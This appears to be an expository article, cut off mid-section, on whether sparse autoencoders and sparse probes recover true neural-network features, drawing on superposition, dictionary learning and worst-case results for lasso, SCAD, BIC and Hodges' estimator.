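# Do sparse autoencoders and sparse probes recover true features in the worst case?

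## Features, sparse methods and what a worst-case guarantee is

A neural network processes an input, such as a passage of text, in layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers called the activation. In a large language model, this vector has thousands of entries, few of which mean anything to a person on their own. Interpretability researchers try to translate activations into terms that people can check. Two of their standard tools depend on sparsity, the assumption that only a few of many possible components matter at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A sparse probe is a classifier that predicts a labelled concept, such as "this text is in French", from a few of the numbers in the activation.

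Researchers often read the output of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and sparse probes as showing which features a network represents and where it represents them. Whether that reading is right is partly an empirical question and partly a mathematical one. Statisticians argued over the same question for sparse regression well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Much of their argument depended on the fact that a method can work on every problem in a class, given enough data for each, even when no single sample size is enough for all of them.

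### Features as directions, and more of them than dimensions

The field has no agreed definition of "feature". Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, settle for an interpretable property of the input that most humans would recognise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, find that definition too narrow, since a network may rely on properties that people do not understand. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too broad, because "cat plus car" would then qualify. They lean towards defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but concede that this is slightly circular. A theorem about recovering the true features has to start from a list of them, and most such theorems assume one by positing a set of directions and generating the activations from it.

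The assumption behind this set-up is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In the notation of Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*,

$$y = \Phi x + \xi .$$

Here $y$ is an activation with $n$ entries. The matrix $\Phi$ is the dictionary, whose $m$ columns $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_m$ are the feature directions, each of length one. The vector $x$ is the code, which gives the strength of each feature on this input, and $\xi$ is noise or anything else the features don't explain. The code is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. Its support is the set of positions where its entries are non-zero.

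If there are no more features than dimensions, their directions can all be perpendicular, and the inner product of $y$ with $\varphi_i$ then gives the strength of feature $i$ with no contribution from the others. But many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions ($m > n$) along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Levine notes that the number of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products stay below a fixed small $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially with $n$, so a high-dimensional space has room for many such directions.

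Neurons that respond to more than one feature are weak evidence for superposition on their own. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that if two features lie along perpendicular neuron axes and both are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. The definition they adopt therefore requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can read every feature back to within a stated tolerance.

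A small case shows what the overlap costs. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to squeeze five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, and the rest are 144° apart. Suppose features 1 and 2 are active with strength 1, so that $y = \varphi_1 + \varphi_2$. Projecting $y$ on $\varphi_1$ gives

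$$\langle \varphi_1, y\rangle = 1 + \cos 72^\circ \approx 1.31$$

instead of 1. The surplus of 0.31 is interference from feature 2. The table gives all five projections for this input, and for a second input on which features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are active.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
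| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Networks commonly apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. On the first input, a ReLU removes the three negative readings and leaves the correct pair of features, each 31% too strong. On the second input, the largest reading belongs to feature 2, which is absent. A better decoder would not help here, because $\varphi_1 + \varphi_3$ equals $0.618\,\varphi_2$ exactly, so the activation is the same vector that feature 2 alone would produce at strength 0.618. If features may take any positive strength, no method can tell the two explanations apart from the activation alone, and a method that looks for the sparsest explanation picks feature 2.

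Theorems limit such collisions by bounding the coherence of the dictionary, which is the largest absolute inner product between two different directions. The pentagon has a coherence of 0.81, the lowest possible for five directions in a plane. Real activation spaces have thousands of dimensions and allow much lower coherence, but it is always above zero when $m > n$.

### Sparse regression, sparse coding and dictionary learning

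How hard it is to find the features depends on what one already has. The easiest case is sparse regression, in which somebody supplies labels. For each input there is a vector $a$ of candidate predictors and a label $c$, for instance whether the text is French, and the task is to find the few coordinates of $a$ on which the label depends. Sparse probing is this problem applied to a network. Gurnee and colleagues define a $k$-sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients. In the logistic version, the estimated probability that the concept is present is

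$$\sigma(\beta_0 + \beta^\top a), \qquad \|\beta\|_0 \le k,$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\|\beta\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries of $\beta$.

Choosing the neurons for a sparse probe is hard, although fitting the coefficients afterwards is easy. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 1.4 billion subsets of three, and the general selection problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Most probing work therefore scores neurons one at a time, for example by how far their average value differs between inputs with and without the concept, and keeps the top $k$. Gurnee and colleagues add an exact search that certifies the best subset for small $k$. For larger $k$, they repeatedly refit the probe and discard the neurons with the smallest coefficients.

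The candidate predictors in a sparse probe can be neurons or the latents (hidden units) of an SAE. Neurons are a sensible choice where a nonlinearity acts on each one separately, because that gives a reason to expect features to line up with the individual axes. There is no such reason in the residual stream, the vector that a language model's layers read from and add to, so one can probe SAE latents there instead. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this for sentiment in a 70-million-parameter model, using logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients to select label-relevant latents from 512 candidates.

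In sparse coding there are no labels, but the dictionary $\Phi$ is known, and we want to find the code $x$ behind a given activation $y$. With more features than dimensions, the equation $y = \Phi x$ has infinitely many solutions, so we use sparsity to choose one. The standard method, from compressed sensing, is a convex optimisation that finds the $z$ with the smallest sum of absolute values, $\|z\|_1$, among all $z$ with $\Phi z = y$. It provably returns the true sparse code when the dictionary has a property such as restricted isometry, which means roughly that $\Phi$ nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector.

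An interpretability researcher with a trained network has no labels for most features and no dictionary, because, as Levine notes, the feature directions do not come with the weights. The researcher can only run inputs through the network, collect activations $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(N)}$, and infer $\Phi$ and all the codes together. This problem is called dictionary learning, and it is the one an SAE attempts to solve. Even a perfect solution is not unique, because renumbering the features leaves the activations unchanged, as does doubling the length of a direction while halving its strength in every code. Recovery in dictionary learning therefore always means recovery up to relabelling and rescaling.

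### The sparse autoencoder in formulas

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation into a code $z$ with $M$ entries, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximate activation $\hat y$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the common baseline as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(y - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat y = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}},$$

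and training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise the average over many activations of

$$\mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat y\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes the entries of the code towards zero, with a strength set by $\lambda$. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the learned dictionary, the SAE's candidates for the $\varphi_i$. Implementations usually hold these columns at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the codes and lengthening the columns. The engineer chooses the width $M$ without knowing the number $m$ of true features, so the two need not be related.

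The L1 penalty has a side effect that a single latent is enough to show. If the activation is a unit direction times $a$, and the latent for that direction takes the value $z \ge 0$, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$ (or at zero, if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$). Every active feature comes out too weak by the same amount. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK version,

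$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(y - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat y\|_2^2 ,$$

in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero, so that no penalty is necessary. They trained such an SAE with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4.

TopK makes each latent's value depend on the other latents, which makes it awkward to read latents separately. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) works around this by training with TopK and $k = 64$ on GPT-4o, then replacing TopK when probing with a fixed threshold, shared by all latents, that leaves an average of 64 active per token.

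In either version, the encoder is much simpler than a sparse-coding algorithm. It applies one linear map and one simple nonlinearity, whereas the convex programme solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. One rationale for this restriction is that the network's own next layer may be unable to use a representation that takes an iterative solver to read, though Shi and colleagues report that this is still untested. Because the encoder is so limited, an SAE can have a perfect dictionary and still compute wrong codes.

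### What counts as recovery

The phrase "the SAE found the features" can mean that it found the directions, the codes or the supports. Recovery of directions means that for each true $\varphi_i$, some column of the learned dictionary points the same way. Experimenters usually score this by cosine similarity, the inner product of the two unit vectors. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the convention that a true direction counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with the best-matching learned direction exceeds a threshold, typically with the sign ignored. Extra latents that match no true direction do not lower this score. Recovery of codes means that, after matching and rescaling, the SAE's $z$ is close to the true $x$ on each activation. Recovery of supports means only that the right entries are non-zero.

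The pentagon example shows why recovering the directions, the support and the code should be treated separately. When features 1 and 2 are active, projection followed by a ReLU gets the support right but the strengths wrong. When features 1 and 3 are active, a decoder given the exact directions can still return a wrong support and a wrong code. Theorems have to make the same separation. For example, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares pairs of SAEs fitted to the same activations, states one conclusion for the dictionaries and another for the codes.

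Good reconstruction guarantees none of the three. Take two true features with perpendicular directions $\varphi_1 = (1,0)$ and $\varphi_2 = (0,1)$, and suppose that whenever they occur they occur together, half the time with strengths $(2,1)$ and half the time with strengths $(1,2)$. The activations are then the points $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Now consider an SAE whose two learned directions are

$$d_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,1), \qquad d_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1,2).$$

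The wrong dictionary reconstructs both activations perfectly, each with a single latent at strength $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. The cosine similarity between $d_1$ and $\varphi_1$ is 0.89, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects both learned directions, but a threshold of 0.8 accepts them. The codes and their supports are wrong, since one latent is active where two features are present. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, but the L1 penalty per activation is $3\lambda$ for the true one and $2.24\lambda$ for the wrong one, so the wrong one has the lower training loss. Under TopK with $k = 1$, only the wrong dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly.

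The example is contrived because the two features never occur apart. But Gao and colleagues note more generally, in a footnote, that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ can reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, which leaves its dictionary with no structure. Reconstruction and sparsity are therefore not enough to single out the true features, and the theorems add an assumption about the dictionary, the codes or both.

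### Guarantees for each model and guarantees for all

A theorem that guarantees recovery may guarantee it only on average over inputs. Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension along opposite directions, so that the activation is $x_1 - x_2$. Each feature is independently present with probability $p$. A ReLU decoder interprets a positive activation as feature 1 and a negative one as feature 2. It errs only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero and it outputs neither. The decoder explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 99% for $p = 0.01$. At that value of $p$, both features are present on one input in ten thousand, and the decoder is wrong about both on every such input.

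A method can therefore average near 100% and still be certain to fail on particular inputs. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the toy autoencoder's mean squared loss, which leave open how large the error is on any one input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) treats typical and worst-case inputs separately, for a ReLU decoder and features that are either on or off. When the active features are chosen at random and the dictionary is suitably spread out, the decoder identifies them with high probability, even if their expected number is on the order of the dimension divided by the logarithm of the total number of features. The paper also gives a sharp criterion, computable for a given dictionary, for how many features can be active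 at once in the worst case.

The worst case can also be taken over networks. The parameter $\theta$ contains everything unknown about the source of the data. In sparse regression, $\theta$ is the vector of true coefficients. In dictionary learning, it consists of the dictionary $\Phi$ and the distributions of the codes and the noise. The model class $\Theta$ is the set of all $\theta$ that a theorem allows, for example all dictionaries with coherence below some $\mu$ and codes with at most $s$ non-zero entries. If the linear model holds, one layer of one trained network corresponds to one point in such a class.

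A pointwise guarantee says that for each model in the class there is a sample size that suffices. A uniform guarantee says that one sample size suffices for all models in the class. Writing $\mathrm{err}_N(\theta)$ for the probability that the method fails on $N$ samples from $\theta$, the two read

$$\text{pointwise:}\quad \forall \varepsilon > 0\;\; \forall \theta \in \Theta\;\; \exists N_0\;\; \forall N \ge N_0:\; \mathrm{err}_N(\theta) \le \varepsilon,$$

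$$\text{uniform:}\quad \forall \varepsilon > 0\;\; \exists N_0\;\; \forall \theta \in \Theta\;\; \forall N \ge N_0:\; \mathrm{err}_N(\theta) \le \varepsilon .$$

The only difference is whether $N_0$ comes after $\theta$, and so may depend on it, or before.

Suppose we want to know whether a neuron's true coefficient $\theta$ is non-zero, and an estimate from $N$ samples has a standard error of $1/\sqrt N$. For $\theta$ to be three standard errors above zero, we need $N = 9/\theta^2$ samples, which is 900 for $\theta = 0.1$, 90,000 for $\theta = 0.01$ and nine million for $\theta = 0.001$. We can detect any given non-zero coefficient with enough samples, but no single sample size is enough for all of them. A researcher with 90,000 samples who knows only the pointwise guarantee therefore cannot tell whether she has enough, because the answer depends on the unknown $\theta$.

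The usual fix is to restrict the class with a minimum signal condition. If every non-zero coefficient is at least 0.01 in size, then 90,000 samples meet the three-standard-error mark for the whole class. This condition turns a pointwise guarantee into a uniform one by assuming that the hard cases don't occur. Whether they occur in a real network is an empirical question.

Statisticians usually state all this in terms of risk. A loss function $L$ puts a number on how wrong an estimate is, and the risk of a method at $\theta$ is its expected loss when $\theta$ is the truth. The maximal risk is the largest risk over the class:

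$$R_N(\hat\theta, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(\hat\theta_N, \theta)\big], \qquad R_N^{\max}(\hat\theta) = \sup_{\theta \in \Theta} R_N(\hat\theta, \theta).$$

The loss can be squared error, the angle between learned and true directions, or 1 for a wrong support and 0 for a right one. Since errors usually shrink as data accumulate, theorists often rescale the loss by the size of error expected at sample size $N$, so a constant risk means that error shrinks at the expected rate. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) uses a scaled risk and gives examples of estimators whose risk converges at every fixed parameter, while the maximum over parameters can approach the largest value the loss function can take. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, prove a similar result for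 every estimator with a certain sparsity property. This includes estimators with the oracle property, which in large samples estimate as well as if the true support were known.

Maximal risk can be high for reasons unrelated to sample size. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3, each at strength 1, yield the same activation as feature 2 at strength 0.618. Any decoder, even a randomized one, therefore names the wrong support with probability at least one half on at least one of these two codes. If the model class contains both codes, the maximal risk for the support is at least one half for every method, however much data it has. The support is then not identifiable. This failure is more serious than the one with the small coefficient, where more data always helps eventually.

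A worst-case claim therefore depends heavily on the choice of class. If the class is too broad, every method fails on it, though perhaps only at dictionaries that no training run would produce. A very narrow class can let almost any method succeed, but it can also exclude the network one wants to examine. How broad the class should be depends partly on who picks the network. If the network came from ordinary training, one can argue that the extreme points of the class hardly matter, but this requires evidence about what training produces. If an adversary picks the network to defeat the method, the maximal risk is the relevant measure.

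## The case that sparse regression finds the right variables

The most confident claims about finding a true support come from sparse regression, the problem that a sparse probe poses. With $N$ labelled inputs and $p$ candidate predictors, the label of input $i$ is

$$c_i = \beta^\top a_i + w_i .$$

Here $a_i$ contains the values of the predictors, $w_i$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the support $S$ of $\beta$ contains only $s$ of the $p$ positions. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared prediction errors, almost never returns a coefficient of exactly zero, so it can't be used alone to identify the support.

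### The oracle property

Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, set a standard for methods that do name one. They compare a method with an oracle, an imaginary statistician who knows $S$ in advance and fits only those $s$ coefficients. A method has the oracle property if, as $N$ grows and $\beta$ stays fixed,

$$\Pr(\hat S = S) \to 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt N\,(\hat\beta_S - \beta_S) \to \mathcal N\big(0,\ \sigma^2 C_{SS}^{-1}\big),$$

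where $\hat S$ is the estimated support, $C$ is the covariance matrix of the predictors and $C_{SS}$ is its block for the true ones. In words, the method finds the support with probability tending to one, and its non-zero coefficients have the same limiting distribution as the oracle's.

Knowing the support, as the oracle does, can reduce the variance of the estimated coefficients. In an example with three predictors, each with variance one, the label depends on $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are uncorrelated and both have coefficient 1, but not on $a_3$, which has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Least squares estimates $\beta_1$ with a variance of $2.29\,\sigma^2/N$ when it uses all three predictors and $\sigma^2/N$ when it uses only $a_1$ and $a_2$. Knowing the support therefore reduces the variance as much as having 2.3 times the data would. A method with the oracle property achieves the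 same reduction in the limit without knowing the support.

Fan and Li acknowledge that this resembles Hodges' much older estimator of a mean. In its simplest form, that estimator is the sample average, set to zero whenever the average is smaller than $N^{-1/4}$ in absolute value. With 10,000 observations of variance one, the cutoff is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. If the true mean is zero, the average would have to be off by ten standard errors to reach the cutoff, and if the true mean is 0.5, the cutoff has practically no effect. Fan and Li describe the estimator as correct at zero without being less accurate elsewhere. Leeb and Pötscher reject this reading because the maximal risk diverges. The favourable reading still spread widely. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection*, itself critical, lists extensions to survival analysis, panel data, additive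 models and many other settings.

### How SCAD, the adaptive lasso and BIC attain it

The usual starting point is the lasso, which adds to least squares the same L1 penalty that appears in the loss of a sparse autoencoder:

$$\min_b\ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (c_i - b^\top a_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^p |b_j| .$$

If the predictors are uncorrelated and have variance one, the lasso splits into a separate problem for each coefficient. It then moves each least-squares estimate towards zero by $\lambda$, the same constant shrinkage that the penalty causes in an SAE, and returns zero if the estimate was smaller than $\lambda$ in absolute value.

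Fan and Li's remedy is the smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty, or SCAD. It replaces $\lambda|b|$ with a function $p_\lambda(|b|)$ whose slope is

$$p'_\lambda(t) = \begin{cases} \lambda & 0 < t \le \lambda,\\ (3.7\lambda - t)/2.7 & \lambda < t \le 3.7\lambda,\\ 0 & t > 3.7\lambda .\end{cases}$$

Near zero the penalty rises as steeply as the lasso's, and this sharp corner produces exact zeros. It then bends over, and from $3.7\lambda$ onwards it is flat, so it exerts no pull on large coefficients. The gradual bend keeps the estimate continuous in the data. Selecting a best subset of predictors lacks that continuity, because a tiny change in the data can make a coefficient jump from zero to its full value. (Any constant above 2 would do in place of 3.7, which Fan and Li picked from a calculation of average risk.)

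The table gives the outcome for four least-squares estimates when every method has its cutoff at 0.1.

| Least squares | Lasso | SCAD | Adaptive lasso | Best subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

SCAD has the oracle property if $\lambda \to 0$ while $\sqrt N \lambda \to \infty$. Under the first condition, the cutoff and the whole range in which SCAD shrinks coefficients eventually fall below the size of any fixed non-zero coefficient. The noise in a coefficient has size $\sigma/\sqrt N$, so under the second condition the cutoff grows without limit when measured in standard errors, which removes the irrelevant predictors. The choice $\lambda = N^{-1/4}$ satisfies both conditions. As $N$ grows from ten thousand to a hundred million inputs, this cutoff falls from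 0.1 to 0.01, but with $\sigma = 1$ it rises from 10 to 100 standard errors.

Fan and Li prove that the SCAD objective has a local optimum with the oracle property, but because the objective is not convex, an algorithm may stop at a different local optimum. Zou and Li (2008), in *One-Step Sparse Estimates in Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood Models*, call the optimisation computationally challenging and propose a new algorithm for it.

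Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, avoids the problem by keeping the L1 penalty and giving each coefficient its own weight. The adaptive lasso first computes an ordinary estimate $\tilde\beta$, for instance by least squares, and then solves the lasso with the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{j=1}^p \frac{|b_j|}{|\tilde\beta_j|^\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 0 .$$

This is still a convex problem, which standard lasso software can solve. With $\gamma = 1$, the weight on a relevant predictor converges to $1/|\beta_j|$. For an irrelevant predictor, $\tilde\beta_j$ is noise of order $1/\sqrt N$, so its weight grows like $\sqrt N$. In the scaling used here, Zou's conditions for the oracle property become $\sqrt N\lambda \to 0$ and $N\lambda \to \infty$, which $\lambda = N^{-3/4}$ satisfies. The effective penalty on a relevant coefficient is then of order $N^{-3/4}$, which is negligible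 beside its standard error, while the effective penalty on an irrelevant one is of order $N^{-1/4}$, which is much larger than the noise. Both Zou's theorem and Fan and Li's extend to logistic regression, the form that sparse probes commonly take.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) gets there without shrinking anything. It scores each subset of predictors by

$$N \log(\mathrm{RSS}/N) + k \log N,$$

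where RSS is the sum of squared errors after a least-squares fit on the subset and $k$ is the number of predictors in it, and it selects the subset with the lowest score. Adding one irrelevant predictor lowers the first term by roughly the square of a standard normal variable. The chance that this exceeds the charge of $\log N$ is about 3% for $N = 100$ and 0.07% for $N = 90{,}000$. Omitting a relevant predictor raises the first term in proportion to $N$, which a saving of $\log N$ cannot offset for long. BIC therefore selects the true subset with probability tending to one, and Leeb and Pötscher confirm that the estimator one computes afterwards has the oracle property. Akaike's criterion (AIC), which charges 2 per predictor instead of $\log N$, would admit a single irrelevant predictor about 16% of the time however large the sample.

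BIC needs no special conditions on the correlations between predictors, but it requires the same search over subsets that limits exact sparse probing to a few neurons.

### Why the plain lasso needs more

Even with uncorrelated predictors, the lasso cannot satisfy both parts of the oracle property. Reliably removing the irrelevant predictors requires $\sqrt N\lambda \to \infty$. But the lasso also shrinks every relevant coefficient by $\lambda$, so under that condition the bias grows without bound relative to the standard error. Fan and Li conjectured for this reason that the lasso lacks the oracle property, and Zou proved it.

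One might accept the bias and use the lasso only to find the support, refitting the coefficients afterwards. With correlated predictors that can fail too. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, derive what they call the irrepresentable condition. For some $\eta > 0$, every irrelevant predictor $j$ must satisfy

$$\big|\, C_{jS}\, C_{SS}^{-1}\, \mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)\,\big| \le 1 - \eta .$$

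The entries of $C_{jS}C_{SS}^{-1}$ are the coefficients from regressing predictor $j$ on the true predictors. The condition multiplies each one by the sign of the corresponding true coefficient and limits the sum. Zhao and Yu prove that, for a fixed set of predictors, this condition is sufficient for the lasso to find the support and the signs with probability tending to one. A slightly weaker version, which only requires the sum to be below 1, is necessary even if one can choose the best $\lambda$ for each dataset.

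The three predictors from above violate it. Since $a_1$ and $a_2$ are uncorrelated, the total for $a_3$ is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$. Suppose that data are unlimited and that the lasso uses only $a_1$ and $a_2$. It shrinks both coefficients from 1 to $1 - \lambda$, which leaves $\lambda a_1 + \lambda a_2$ unexplained, apart from noise. The lasso holds a coefficient at zero only if that predictor's covariance with the unexplained part is at most $\lambda$. For $a_3$ this covariance is

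$$0.6\lambda + 0.6\lambda = 1.2\lambda,$$

so $a_3$ enters. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the lasso solution is $(0.857,\ 0.857,\ 0.071)$, where the right support would have required $(0.9,\ 0.9,\ 0)$. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the false coefficient in proportion but never removes it. A larger one makes matters worse, and for $\lambda$ between 0.7 and 1.2 the lasso selects $a_3$ and nothing else. Zhao and Yu trace such failures to the shrinkage itself: the lasso weakens the true coefficients, and a correlated bystander makes up part of the loss.

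Whether the lasso selects $a_3$ also depends on the signs of the true coefficients. If $\beta_2$ were $-1$ instead of $1$, the total would be $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ and the lasso would leave $a_3$ out. Zhao and Yu tested two similar cases with 1,000 samples, building the irrelevant predictor from two thirds of each true one plus noise. When the true coefficients were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the irrelevant predictor before either true one and never removed it. When they were −2 and 3, the lasso recovered the support at a suitable $\lambda$. A user does not know the signs beforehand, so to be safe the absolute values of the coefficients in $C_{jS}C_{SS}^{-1}$ must add up to less than 1.

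How strict this condition is depends mostly on $s$, the number of relevant predictors. Zhao and Yu show that the condition holds if all correlations between predictors stay below $1/(2s-1)$ by a fixed factor. This is a bound on coherence, applied to predictors instead of dictionary directions. The threshold $1/(2s-1)$ is 0.11 for five relevant predictors and 0.01 for fifty. Some strongly correlated designs still satisfy the condition, for example when the correlation between predictors $i$ and $j$ is $\rho^{|i-j|}$ with $0 < \rho < 1$. But when Zhao and Yu drew covariance matrices at random, the condition held in 83% of cases with 4 relevant predictors out of 32, in 22% with 8 out of 32, and in none of 1,000 with 64 out of 256. *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data* (Meinshausen and Yu, 2008) also describes the condition as easy to violate.

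The adaptive lasso avoids this failure because it penalizes $a_3$ much more heavily than the others. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1$, the least-squares coefficient of $a_3$ is typically about 0.02 in size, which gives it a weight of about 50, while $a_1$ and $a_2$ have weights near 1. The covariance that let $a_3$ into the lasso solution is still about $1.2\lambda$ plus a little noise, but it would now have to exceed roughly $50\lambda$. Zou compared the two methods on a design that violates the condition, with three relevant predictors and one irrelevant one. He computed the lasso solution for every $\lambda$ and checked whether any of them had the true support. One did in 55% of runs with 60 samples, and in 53% with 300 samples and less noise. For the adaptive lasso with $\gamma = 1$, the rates were 67% and 100%. The adaptive lasso needs a consistent first estimate, however. Least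 squares supplies one when $N$ comfortably exceeds $p$, but Zou left open the case of more predictors than samples.

### The minimum signal condition

The oracle theorems above are pointwise guarantees, so they hold without a lower limit on the size of the non-zero coefficients. But a user with a given dataset needs such a limit, and the noise determines how large that limit must be.

With uncorrelated predictors, each irrelevant one has a least-squares coefficient that is pure noise with standard error $\sigma/\sqrt N$. The largest of $p$ such noise terms is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log p/N}$ in absolute value. A cutoff that excludes all of them must lie above this level, and a true coefficient must in turn lie above the cutoff. Guarantees for the whole support therefore assume

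$$\min_{j \in S} |\beta_j| \ \ge\ K \sigma \sqrt{\frac{\log p}{N}},$$

where the constant $K$ depends on the method and the correlations. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm. For $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 inputs, the largest noise term is about 0.039 with 2,048 candidates and about 0.058 with 16 million.

Wainwright's *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (2006) obtains the same order for the lasso with correlated predictors. It requires $\lambda$ to be large compared with $\sqrt{\log(p-s)/N}$, so that noise does not lead the lasso to select irrelevant predictors. It also requires the smallest true coefficient to be large compared with $\lambda$, so that shrinkage does not set it to zero.

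No method can do without some such floor. With a single predictor, normal noise and a coefficient that is either zero or exactly one standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt N$, the two cases produce such similar data that every decision rule errs at least 31% of the time in one of them. Methods that reliably identify zero coefficients miss small ones even more often. Leeb and Pötscher show, in the proof of their theorem on maximal risk, that if a method reports zero with probability tending to one when all coefficients are zero, it also does so when they equal fixed multiples of $1/\sqrt N$. For example, BIC with 90,000 inputs keeps a predictor only if its estimate is at least 3.4 standard errors from zero, so it finds a true coefficient of two standard errors only about 8% of the time.

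When every nonzero coefficient is above the floor in absolute value, Wainwright's bound on the probability of failure depends on the true coefficients only through how many are nonzero and the smallest absolute value among those. If the predictors also satisfy his correlation conditions with a fixed margin, the guarantee therefore holds uniformly over all such $\beta$.

### What a user gains

The sample sizes can be surprisingly modest. For independent, normally distributed predictors, Wainwright finds a sharp threshold for the lasso near

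$$N = 2s\log(p-s) + s + 1 .$$

In large problems, if the coefficients are large enough, the lasso finds the support with high probability when the number of inputs is above the threshold and fails with high probability when it is below. With ten relevant predictors, the threshold is 163 inputs for 2,048 candidates and 343 for 16 million. If neurons or SAE latents met these assumptions, a few hundred labelled texts would be enough to identify which of them a label depends on.

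The user can also estimate the selected coefficients almost as well as the oracle would. Fan and Li simulated a logistic regression with 200 observations and five irrelevant candidate predictors. On average, SCAD set the coefficients of 4.98 of the five to zero. Its median error was 26% of the unpenalised fit's, which equalled the oracle's to the nearest per cent. The lasso's was 53%. The user can also compute confidence intervals, using Fan and Li's formula for standard errors. In a linear example with 60 observations, the formula typically gave a standard error of 0.161 for the first coefficient, which matched the actual spread of the estimates over 100 simulated datasets.

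The advantage depends on the non-zero coefficients being well above the noise level. That linear example has eight predictors, $\sigma = 1$, and a smallest non-zero coefficient of 1.5, which is nearly six times the rough noise level $\sigma\sqrt{2\log p/N}$. SCAD's median error was 44% of that of least squares, compared with 65% for the lasso and 30% for the oracle. With 40 observations and $\sigma = 3$, the same coefficient is only about one and a half times the noise level. SCAD then dropped a true predictor in roughly a quarter of the datasets, and its relative error was 69%, higher than the lasso's 63%.

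## The case that sparsity tuning fails in the worst case

SCAD did worse than the lasso on 40 noisy observations, but this gap would disappear with more data because the coefficients stay fixed while the standard errors shrink. Leeb and Pötscher instead study how large the error can be at each sample size when the coefficients can be the least favourable ones for that size. Worst-case error is already a problem for Hodges' estimator, which estimates a single mean.

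### Hodges' estimator

Hodges' estimator returns 0 when the sample average is below a cutoff of $N^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 observations of variance one, the cutoff is 0.1, or ten standard errors. The estimator does well when the true mean is 0 or 0.5. But if the true mean is 0.08, the average passes the cutoff only when it is at least two standard errors too high, so the estimator returns 0 about 98% of the time. Any ordinary significance test would detect a mean of 0.08, because it is eight standard errors from zero.

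Each report of 0 has a squared error of $0.08^2 = 0.0064$, while the expected squared error of the sample average is $1/N = 0.0001$. Multiplying by $N$ gives the sample average a scaled error of 1 at every sample size, and Hodges' estimator a scaled error of about 63. With more data the comparison gets worse. For a true mean at 80% of the cutoff, the scaled error is about

$$N\,(0.8\,N^{-1/4})^2 = 0.64\sqrt N ,$$

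or 640 for a million observations. The table gives the scaled error at several true means.

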